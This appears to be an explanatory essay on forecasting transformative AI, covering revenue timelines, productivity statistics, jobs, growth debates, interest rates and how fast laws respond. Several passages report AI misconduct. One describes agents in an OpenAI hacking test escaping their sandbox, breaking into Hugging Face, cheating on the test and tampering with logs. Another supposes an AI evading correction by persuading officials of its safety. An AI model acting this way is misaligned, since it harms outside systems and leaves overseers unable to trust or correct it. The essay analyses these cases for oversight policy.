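The AI Futures Project uses revenue to estimate when a lab will have an automated coder, meaning AI worth more to the lab than its human software engineers. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* relates the leading company's revenue to its models' score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark that METR also used, rather than simply extending revenue over time. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index.

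They then guess how much the leading company will be earning when it first has an automated coder, and work out what score that implies. The rest of their model estimates when AI will reach that score. This lets them account for what a revenue trend would miss, such as slower growth in data centres or AI that speeds up its own development.

The index was rising by 15 points a year in August, which would imply tenfold revenue growth, and Anthropic had indeed grown that fast for several years. The forecasters expected a slowdown and used five- to sevenfold growth as their median. Here is a simplified calculation with an invented threshold of $1 trillion:

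years = log(threshold ÷ current revenue) ÷ log(yearly growth)

If Anthropic's revenue grows sixfold a year from $81 billion at the end of October 2026, it will reach the $1 trillion threshold in 1.4 years, or about March 2028. At its actual pace since the end of July, about 2.4-fold a year, it would take 2.9 years, until about September 2029. Doubling the threshold to $2 trillion delays the first date by only about five months. The estimated date therefore depends fairly little on the threshold, but a lasting slowdown in revenue growth would push it back by more than a year.

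A commenter on Kokotajlo and colleagues' April update suggested watching for when AI coding is about to earn more than all software engineers combined. This marker is intuitive, but competition could push the price of AI coding far below what engineers earn, so a lab could have an automated coder long before its revenue reached that level. Revenue might also pass that level before an automated coder existed, because customers were paying for something else.

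The forecasters also acknowledge that a lab can raise revenue without improving its models, by using more of its chips to serve customers or by changing its profit margin. Revenue may also stop rising exponentially with the index. They give more weight to the coding speed-up than to revenue, partly because it is clearer what speed-up an automated coder would provide.

Kokotajlo took some confidence from the agreement between the revenue method and the project's two other methods. That agreement deserves some weight, but the same few people guessed the inputs to all three. They tried not to look at the results while guessing, but admit they may still have favoured numbers that fitted their existing views.

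Lifland and colleagues didn't list revenue among the methods behind their November forecasts. No one could have inferred from customers' payments what METR found inside Anthropic, because a lab can use its best model for months before selling it. During that time, the model may speed up research without earning revenue.

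## Reading output, productivity and jobs

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff depends only on world output, and AI revenue is too small to show up there. The test is whether output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (AI Impacts, 2020) quotes his full wording, which adds that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one. Output doubles in eight years if it grows by about 9% a year, and in two years at 41%.

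### The doubling test in numbers

Suppose AI can replace people at any kind of work, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year. The table counts down to the end of the first year in which total output doubles.

| Years before the end | AI output | Total output | AI's share | Growth over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 101.2 | 1.2% | 0.8% |
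| 4 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 3.6% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 10% | 7.1% |
| 2 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 25% | 20% |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 300 | 400 | 75% | 100% |

In the four years before that final year, output rises from 101.2 to 200, just short of a doubling. If human output grew by even 1% a year, total output would double and Christiano's prediction would narrowly come true. But four years before the end, AI still accounts for less than 4% of output, and growth doesn't reach 20% until the year ending two years later. Someone watching only the output figures would probably recognise the explosion with about two years to go.

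OpenAI and Anthropic together have revenue of about $150 billion a year, or about 0.15% of world output. If that were all of AI's output and it tripled every year, the first one-year doubling of world output would end in about seven years, and growth would look fairly normal for the first three. Revenue understates what AI produces, so at the same growth rate the doubling would come somewhat sooner.

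The result is sensitive to how fast AI output grows. If AI output quadrupled every year, total output would rise by only half in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and Christiano would be wrong. If AI output grew 2.5-fold a year, total output would nearly triple over those four years, and he would be right. If, instead of AI replacing people, the two produce more together than they would separately, total output starts to rise earlier, which makes a four-year doubling more likely.

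AI Impacts looked for past cases in which world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one fairly clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in 1,000 years although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000. There was probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The industrial revolution was not one of these cases, so it was a slow takeoff by this measure.

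The historical evidence therefore slightly favors Christiano's view. Estimates of output in 10,000 BC are little better than guesses, and only two past revolutions were on the scale of transformative AI, one of which seems to have broken the pattern. Kokotajlo, the corresponding author for the search, has argued that output is the wrong thing to watch.

### Why the figures lag

Output statistics can also miss improvements that have already happened. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call one form of this mismeasurement the productivity J-curve. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology put a lot of effort into training and new procedures. National accounts mostly leave out this investment, so productivity seems to stall or fall. When the new procedures later raise output, there is no recorded investment to explain the rise, and productivity growth is overstated.

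A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. For two years, ten of them stop making products and redesign the firm's work around AI. In the third year, the ten return to production, and each of the 100 workers produces 15% more than before.

| Year | Recorded output | Unrecorded investment | Recorded productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | −10% |
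| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0% |
| 3 | 115 | 0 | +28% |

The workers never became less productive, and their productivity eventually rose by 15% rather than 28%. An economist who looked at this firm in year 2 would conclude that AI was a waste of money.

Because the J-curve can be used to explain any disappointing figure, it is a good explanation only if firms are reorganising, and most don't seem to be. Tabarrok reports a Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to February 2026 in which 64% of firms that used AI had changed nothing about the business in order to use it. Another 15% had trained their staff, and 15% had built new workflows. So little hidden investment can't be holding productivity down very much. Most firms also haven't yet done the work that would produce a later surge.

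Some of AI's benefits may never appear in output and productivity figures. If someone uses a $20 chatbot subscription to write a letter that a lawyer would have written for $300, recorded output can fall by $280 even though the letter is just as good. When AI improves a service without changing its price, statisticians have to estimate the improvement, and they often can't. Highfill and Samuels (2026), who work on the American national accounts, note that the accounts have no line for AI, so they tried to infer its effects from industry data. Their main model suggested that AI raises productivity, but the result was less robust when they changed their assumption about when AI became widespread.

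A third problem is that people spend less on whatever gets cheap. *On not feeling the AGI* quotes the economist Ben Jones on a farmer in Illinois who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine harvester. That productivity would have astonished people in the nineteenth century, but it mainly made corn cheap and did little for GDP.

Suppose people always want equal amounts of two goods, and each takes an hour to make. AI doubles productivity in making the first good every year but never helps with the second. Making one of each takes two hours at first, then 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125, so output grows by 33% in the first year, 20% in the second and 11% in the third. Output can never more than double, because the second good still takes an hour. This slowdown is real and lasts until AI can help with the second good too, whereas the J-curve is a mistake in the statistics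 that time will correct.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues expect generative AI to raise the *level* of productivity, and think its effect on growth depends on how quickly that happens. A 10% rise in productivity adds about 1.9 percentage points a year to growth if it takes five years, but about 0.5 points if it takes twenty.

### Building data centres and using AI

In a Federal Reserve staff paper published on 12 November 2026, Carollo and colleagues found a boom in data centres but only small effects of AI on productivity. American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but they think most of the improvement began before generative AI had spread. The clearest effect so far is on prices, because data centres need so many memory chips and other components that the demand has raised component prices and pushed up overall inflation. They still expect AI's effects on productivity to be large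 and lasting, with most of the change yet to come.

Goldman Sachs had reached a similar conclusion in the spring. Its analysts found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, but they found gains of around 30% in two uses, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*.

Estimates of how much the investment boom has added to American growth vary widely. At the high end, Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo attributed about 1.3 percentage points of recent growth to the boom, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model and found that the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3% in total by the third quarter of 2026.

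Imports probably explain much of the difference. Companies' spending on data centres and the equipment inside them was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending went on imports. Buying a foreign chip adds the same amount to investment and to imports, so it leaves GDP unchanged. The remaining 25% of the extra spending is about 0.3% of GDP (1.3 × 0.25). The model also includes the effects of higher interest rates, which discourage other kinds of building, and of the money that construction workers and suppliers then spend.

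Rising share prices have made shareholders richer and encouraged them to spend more. Furman's estimate doubles to about 0.6% of GDP when it includes this extra spending, with unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower. If the data-centre boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. Other investment has been weak. Excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres, private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and spending on new factories fell by 22% in a year.

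None of this growth comes from *using* AI. A data centre adds to GDP while people are building it, even if it then stands idle, as much of the optical fibre from the 1990s telecoms boom did. The spending is evidence that investors expect AI to be valuable, but the best measure of whether they are right is output per hour in industries that buy AI, such as law, insurance or retail. Furman thinks a small productivity gain from AI is starting to appear, but describes the signs as debatable and left them out of his estimate.

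### Jobs

AI's effects on employment also look small. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total number of employees over the previous six months. According to Tabarrok, 2.8% reported an increase and 2.6% a decrease in the winter of 2023–24. Two years later the figures were 2.3% and 2.0%, so almost 96% reported no change. Giving larger firms more weight makes little difference.

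The answers about tasks may point to a larger effect. Among firms using AI, 44% said it helped with employees' existing work, 11% said it did something nobody had done before, and 10% said it had taken over a task from an employee. Within that last group, the share reporting that AI had taken over a large number of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1% between the two surveys. Such firms are still a tiny part of the economy, about one in 700 if a fifth of firms use AI, a tenth of those have handed it some employees' tasks, and 7.1% of that tenth have handed over a large number.

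A survey like this can miss some job losses that AI causes. If a translation agency shrinks because its customers now use a chatbot, the agency may truthfully answer that its own use of AI eliminated no jobs. The latest answers are also from February 2026, before much of the year's progress in AI agents.

Call centres are a natural place to look for job losses from AI, because chatbots do similar work and employers can easily measure the results. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, Revelio Labs (2026) estimates that employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. This suggests that chatbots may have replaced some workers, but 5.3% in almost three years is a slow decline for one of the most exposed occupations. In the Philippines, the industry association says its members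 added about 60,000 workers in 2025, as reported in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026).

Economists disagree about whether AI is affecting young workers' jobs. Carollo and colleagues see evidence of some effect on people early in their careers and on a few narrow occupations. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive and argues that claims about harm to particular groups are premature. Employers usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, so effects on new workers could be an early sign of wider job losses, but they could also come from an ordinary slowdown in hiring.

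### The case for explosive growth

Growth could accelerate very quickly even if it looks ordinary now. In a standard economic model, each extra machine adds less output than the last when the number of workers stays the same. If owners of capital receive 40% of income, roughly the share in America, ten times as much capital raises output only about 2.5-fold (10^0.4 ≈ 2.5). But if machines can do all the work, ten times as many machines produce ten times as much, and the economy can reinvest the proceeds in still more machines.

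Growth then depends on how quickly machines pay for themselves:

yearly growth = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

Suppose a fully automated economy reinvests 30% of its output and 5% of its machines wear out each year. If a dollar of machines produces 33 cents of output a year, roughly the ratio for all capital today, the economy grows only about 5% a year. At 60 cents it grows 13%, and at a dollar, 25%. Full automation can therefore cause explosive growth without new inventions, but only if AI and robots produce much more per dollar than today's capital does.

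In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider this effect together with others. AI workers can multiply much faster than people, and a larger workforce also produces more ideas, which make everyone more productive. Automating many tasks within a short period adds a further jump in output. They reviewed nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible, but that nobody should yet be very confident of it. In Epoch AI's GATE model, Potlogea and Ho found that growth above 30% a year required automating about 50–70% of tasks.

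### Why Moll and Imas doubt it

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that nothing in growth theory rules out such an explosion. They also think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. But Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, regard growth above 10% a year as extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years and call 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline. They argue that double-digit growth needs all of these to hold:

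- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of on things that still need human workers or scarce materials.
- Somebody can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest in producing it.
- Cyberattacks that use AI don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, and technology then improves explosively.

Moll and Imas recommend thinking about future incomes before choosing a growth rate. If Americans are twice as rich in 15 years, growth will have averaged 4.7% a year. If they are ten times as rich, it will have averaged 16.6%, and another 15 years at that rate would make them a hundred times as rich as today. This is a useful check on casual predictions, but it can't show that the larger numbers are wrong, since a farmer in 1700 would have found modern incomes just as hard to believe.

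Explosive growth may be more likely than it looks from the list, because the assumptions are connected. If each had an independent 60% chance of holding, all five would hold only 8% of the time (0.6⁵). But AI that could quickly automate the whole economy would probably also be able to do research, and it would leave fewer human services for people to spend money on. The first assumption is the weakest, since it requires firms and regulators to move much faster than they have so far, and robots to do the physical work.

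Moll has also bet money on his view, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Imas isn't part of the bet. Moll and Andrew Ho lose if, in any quarter through the end of 2033, American output per person, adjusted for inflation, is at least 15% above its highest level from a year or more earlier. Measuring from the peak excludes recoveries from deep recessions. Moll and Ho would lose $240,000 to the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, or win $60,000 from them, so the bet breaks even at a 20% chance of such growth.

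The odds don't give a precise forecast. MacAskill's side should want a probability well above 20%, because money will be worth less to them if everyone is much richer. Nobody can usefully collect if AI causes a catastrophe. Moll could win even if AI capable of every cognitive task arrives in 2028, provided the economy takes more than five years to make full use of it.

### Anthropic's scenarios

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic, worked out what different kinds of AI progress would do to the American economy by 2030. They attach no probabilities to their three scenarios. The table adds unemployment figures from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) and income shares from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

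| Scenario | Share of tasks AI does or helps with | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Unemployment in 2030 | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | +1.6% | Little change | 59.4% |
| Substantial | 12% | +8.3% | 4.6% | 56.1% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | +32.4% | Nearly 12% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, GDP is growing by 15% a year by 2030, about the rate that would settle Moll's bet. Research contributes little to this growth. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI can't speed up physical experiments, and they leave out rapid progress in robots and some of the ways better AI could lead to still better AI. Growth could therefore be faster than in their extreme scenario, though some of the economists who reviewed the work thought it was already more of a thought experiment.

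The scenarios differ mostly because of their inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows that several well-known forecasts use nearly the same formula:

productivity gain = share of tasks AI affects × share of those worth automating × cost saving × labour's share of the value

The economist Daron Acemoglu multiplied four inputs, 20%, 23%, 27% and 53.5%, to estimate a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used 60%, 50%, 40% and 57%, and got 6.8%. None of their inputs is more than three times Acemoglu's, but their result is about ten times as large. Each input also depends on how capable AI becomes, which is what a forecaster of the gap is trying to find out.

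Economists who expect slow growth usually stress bottlenecks, the tasks AI can't do that hold back the rest. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) describes a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might not be detectable until after 2100. Jones also co-wrote Anthropic's scenarios, one of which has 15% growth within four years. Both results follow from the idea of bottlenecks, but they differ in how quickly the tasks AI can't do disappear.

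We can't tell from today's figures which of the three scenarios is right. Korinek and colleagues find that almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027, so we should expect small effects on jobs and productivity in late 2026 in all three.

### Whether interest rates would signal earlier

Financial markets could in principle give an earlier warning, because investors act on what they expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that transformative AI should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, years before it arrives. People who expect to be much richer will want to borrow and spend now. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save. Either way, lenders would have to offer savers more. A simple version of the theory is:

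real interest rate = impatience + (dislike of uneven spending × expected growth) + yearly risk of extinction

With impatience at 1% and the dislike of uneven spending at 1, the rate is 3% if people expect 2% growth and 21% if they expect 20% growth. A 10% yearly risk of extinction would add about ten percentage points.

In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time, or markets were badly underestimating it.

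Rates have risen a great deal since. Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) reports that real borrowing costs in major economies were at their highest in more than a decade in August 2026. The yield on ten-year American government bonds, not adjusted for inflation, later reached 5.34%, the highest since 2002. But The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reports that strategists at ING attributed only about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth. Inflation and government deficits mattered more. AI companies are also borrowing heavily to build data centres, which can raise rates even if lenders expect nothing transformative.

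Studying the days around model releases helps separate AI from these other causes, and the results fit the theory poorly. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined 30 major releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around them and stayed lower for weeks, mainly after releases that forecasters took as good news about AI progress. Yields fell again in October 2026 during a scare about AI, even though two inflation reports had come in higher than expected (Yardeni, 2026, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*).

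*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* questions the usual interpretation that investors lowered their expectations of growth. AI might also make the future more uncertain, which would lead people to save more and buy safe bonds. Workers who fear for their jobs could do the same. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects more generally that economic growth can take different forms. For example, someone who expects AI to produce medicines that don't exist yet has little reason to borrow and spend more today.

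Even if the theory is right, moderate expectations of explosive growth would be hard to detect in interest rates. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that AI will add ten percentage points to growth in every year of the coming decade. With the numbers above, that raises a ten-year real rate from 3% to only about 3.65%, and a larger government deficit could cause the same change. A 50% chance would raise it to about 6.8%. The ten-year yield was well below 6.8% in October 2026, even before subtracting inflation, so bond investors either didn't expect explosive growth within ten years or didn't respond to that expectation as the theory predicts.

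## Checking whether the gap leaves time to respond

If output figures and interest rates give little warning, people will have to prepare for transformative AI on the strength of other signs. They will also have less time than the length of the gap suggests. It takes a while for anyone to recognise a sign as a warning, and then comes the response time, which runs from that recognition until a law, safeguard or institution is in force:

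usable time = time from first warning sign to point of no return − recognition delay − response time

Suppose the first clear sign of danger appears three years before the point of no return. If people take six months to recognise it and governments take two years to respond, new rules will be in force for the last six months. If governments take three years, the rules will come six months too late.

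### Losing control before output grows

Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, argued in 2020 that the point of no return could easily come before world output starts to grow faster. Both would result from better AI, but they might require different abilities, and each would come after its own delay. Anyone who expects them to coincide has to explain why the abilities and delays should match.

He gave several reasons why power might shift first. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to cost less than the workers it replaces, and companies have to design new products and build factories. A political faction might need only one very capable AI adviser, which could be worth running even at a million dollars a day. An AI system trying to avoid correction might succeed without seizing power, by persuading officials that its safety training had worked and that its critics were paranoid, which many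 respected people would already believe. Rival governments might also keep their best AI to themselves, changing the balance of power without adding much to economic output.

Kokotajlo's main historical example is the growth of the European empires. By 1700, in his account, Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships and forts dominated the oceans. World output was still growing at about its ancient pace and didn't clearly speed up until around 1850. Individual conquests could be quick, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Christiano compared a slow takeoff to an industrial revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the 150 years between 1700 and 1850 would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years.

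Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on this comparison, since other analogies might fit better and nothing in the story corresponds neatly to misaligned AI. His picture of 1700 also exaggerates European control. Indigenous peoples still held much of the interior of the Americas, and Britain conquered most of India later. The example is good evidence that output can be a late signal, but not that every signal will be late, since the people whom Europeans conquered could see the ships.

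Christiano was not convinced, and told Kokotajlo that companies can develop AI products much faster than they developed earlier technologies, so they could deploy each system and speed up the economy before a substantially better one existed. That could still happen, but most firms in 2026 use AI only lightly, so the delay between a new model and its economic effects looks long. Christiano's warnings in November are also much closer to Kokotajlo's view than his earlier position was.

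Kokotajlo later stood by the essay and made its claim a little stronger. He now thought the point of no return would *probably* come before growth accelerated, and that most of the risk from AI lay in scenarios where it came first.

Kokotajlo also proposed a different test for slow takeoff, based on the period before the first possible point of no return. He would check whether smaller failures come before catastrophic ones, the leading AI systems differ from one another, many people are worried, several projects are close together, and the world has become strange. The second half of 2026 meets at least three of these conditions, with serious incidents, public alarm among lab employees and close competition between companies. Takeoff could therefore be slow in Kokotajlo's sense even if output never doubles over four years before it doubles in one year.

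### Why outsiders learn late

People who track AI itself rather than the economy mostly see the models that companies choose to release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that the companies that built the most advanced systems would be the first to use them. This has already happened at Anthropic, whose staff could use a model called Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues).

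How much a six-week delay matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* points out that a two-month lead gives an insider far more information during an intelligence explosion. If AI research runs at twice its old pace, a six-week delay hides as much progress as used to take twelve weeks.

Many safety policies rely on testing a model just before its public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares this to crash tests for cars, which work because the main danger is to the customer. An AI system can cause harm while its developer is still using it privately, when it may also have fewer restrictions. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that companies often use versions that comply with any request, and can let these versions change code or start training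 runs.

Customers' complaints, researchers' tests and journalists' reports provide evidence about a product on sale that its maker doesn't control, but there is no such evidence about a private model. Kwon and Casper contrast private models with nuclear plants, where the American regulator has inspectors on site, and with drugs, for which companies must submit trial plans before testing begins.

The first laws on advanced AI only loosely cover developers' private use of their own systems. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. They require quarterly summaries of the risks, but not the underlying test data or an independent check. The European Union's rules call for a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but the developer decides what counts as material. A 2025 federal proposal would have let regulators enforce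 its rules only after a company released a system.

AI developers could provide more useful evidence. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers report how long their AI agents run without human direction, what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews, and how much internal computation goes to private models. If these reports showed that agents had gone from working alone for an hour to a week, or that reviews had become rare, outsiders would have a warning that didn't depend on sales or employment data.

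Companies have some good reasons to hesitate to publish these details. Competitors could learn how a lab works, and attackers, or the AI itself, could use the details to get around safeguards. If rivals learned that one lab had moved most of its computing power to internal research, they might also do the same. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the sensitive details to regulators and auditors and publishing only summaries. This would solve much of the problem, but the public would depend on what information auditors can demand.

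So far auditors can't demand much from AI companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their best internal models. Any of them could have left the project without METR telling the public, and all could redact private information. METR explicitly mentioned redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected how hard it pushed back. Outsiders had more access than before, but under these terms, the lack of a reported problem isn't evidence that nothing is wrong. The same applies to the parts of METR's October assessment that Anthropic redacted.

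### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident can alert people before economic effects or a company's disclosures do. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when some of them escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just come out, and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI said it never intended to release.

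METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. They had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they seemed more interested in learning how OpenAI was scoring them than in getting the answers, which was the motive given in early reports.

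Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test, even though OpenAI had far more information about its agents. Laws that require companies to report incidents quickly, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, can't make up for this kind of delay, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. If the agents had cheated without attacking anyone outside OpenAI, the public might never have heard of the prototype.

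Understanding an incident takes longer than noticing it. After the break-in, METR called for independent investigators to find out, among other things, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators may also lose one of their best sources of evidence, the reasoning that models write out as they work. When a senator asked Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety lab Apollo Research, how far AI was from communicating in ways people could no longer clearly interpret, he replied "Minus 12 months," implying that it had started doing so a year earlier.

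People outside OpenAI reacted quickly. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown. A week later, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). On 6 August, Rep. Lieu's office published *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026).

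Alarm grew in September, when researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described AI executives asking governments and rivals to impose the restraint they couldn't manage alone. By early October, the person who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports had also resigned, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). These resignations show that some insiders had become more worried, but they also leave fewer worried people with access to the labs' private models.

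Senators from both parties had sent OpenAI questions by 11 September, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). On 29 September the legal group LASST sued to stop OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at the Senate hearing on 30 September. California filed its own suit on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). In December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

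President Trump's tone also changed, though not steadily. In September he dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). By early November he didn't mind "guardrails" (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

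These reactions show that the recognition delay was short, at least for an incident this dramatic, but letters, hearings and lawsuits are not safeguards. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the most ambitious proposal, a September draft by Senate negotiators that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, so a weak final version could leave less protection than before.

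OpenAI acted sooner, deactivating and encrypting the prototype and restricting researchers' access. But Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the episode might have reached the level of risk that OpenAI's policy calls "critical". The company has promised to pause development at that level until it has better controls. When Nolan's article appeared, OpenAI had not confirmed whether the episode had reached it. Setting a threshold in advance saves little time if the company that would have to pause also decides whether the threshold has been reached.

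The government had acted much faster a month earlier, when it already had the legal power. On 12 June it used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds, and Anthropic withdrew both models for all users. The controls ended 18 days later, after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials also had OpenAI limit its rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

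Those measures mainly controlled who could use the models. The Anthropic order also affected the company's own foreign employees, but officials were not trying to stop AI from escaping its developer. Limiting who could buy access to GPT-5.6 couldn't prevent OpenAI from running the test in which the model helped attack Hugging Face.

### How long laws have taken

California's SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026, 37 months after the release of ChatGPT. The European Union's powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models took effect 44 months after the release, and New York's RAISE Act will come into force after 49 months, on 1 January 2027.

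These figures combine the recognition delay with the response time. ChatGPT was a successful product, and few legislators saw it immediately as a reason to regulate advanced AI. Counting from the date when somebody formally proposed each law gives a rather different picture:

| Law | Proposal | In force | Months from ChatGPT | Months from proposal | Date in force if an equally slow law had begun in July 2026 |
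|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 37 | 12 | July 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 49 | 22 | May 2028 |
| EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 44 | 63 | October 2031 |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT came out, so the whole law took 63 months rather than the 44 counted from ChatGPT's release. But the original proposal had no rules specifically for general-purpose models. Legislators added those later, so those rules took less than 63 months.

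The twelve-month figure for California understates how long the state took, because the legislature had already debated a stronger bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. Counting from that bill's introduction in February 2024, California took 23 months. A legislature that had never considered the subject would probably take at least as long.

A law may also do too little once it takes effect. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require developers to publish plans and report risks, and neither would have kept OpenAI's agents in their test environment. The European Commission can fine developers and restrict their access to the market, but it has to investigate first, and market restrictions do little to stop a model that nobody sells.

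If lawmakers respond to the July break-in at California's best pace, a new law could be in force by July 2027. The AI Futures Project's forecasters think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive that year, so the law might have a few months to work before then, or none. If the point of no return is ten years away, a law that takes 63 months to come into force would still have almost five years to work.

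Governments could save much of this time by writing rules before they need them. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement calls for roughly this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that its signatories want the option of a pause later, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause now. The statement says the tools for this don't exist yet. Until they do, a government that decided to slow every developer down would also have to work out how to check that they had slowed down.

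### How long workers need

Losing a job is usually reversible, so the point of no return isn't the right deadline for helping workers. Adjusting still takes years. In a US Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, about two thirds of people who had lost a job in 2021–2023 that they had held for at least three years were working again in January 2024.

A new job may also pay less. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) found that long-serving employees in Pennsylvania who left struggling firms still earned about 25% less than expected several years later. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the call centre workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs. These jobs usually paid less, and AI may affect many of them next.

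These workers were also looking for jobs while most other people kept theirs. If AI replaced a large share of office workers within a year or two, many more people would compete for the remaining jobs, and employers would have less need to retrain them. Past re-employment rates are therefore a better guide to a ten-year gap than to a two-year gap.

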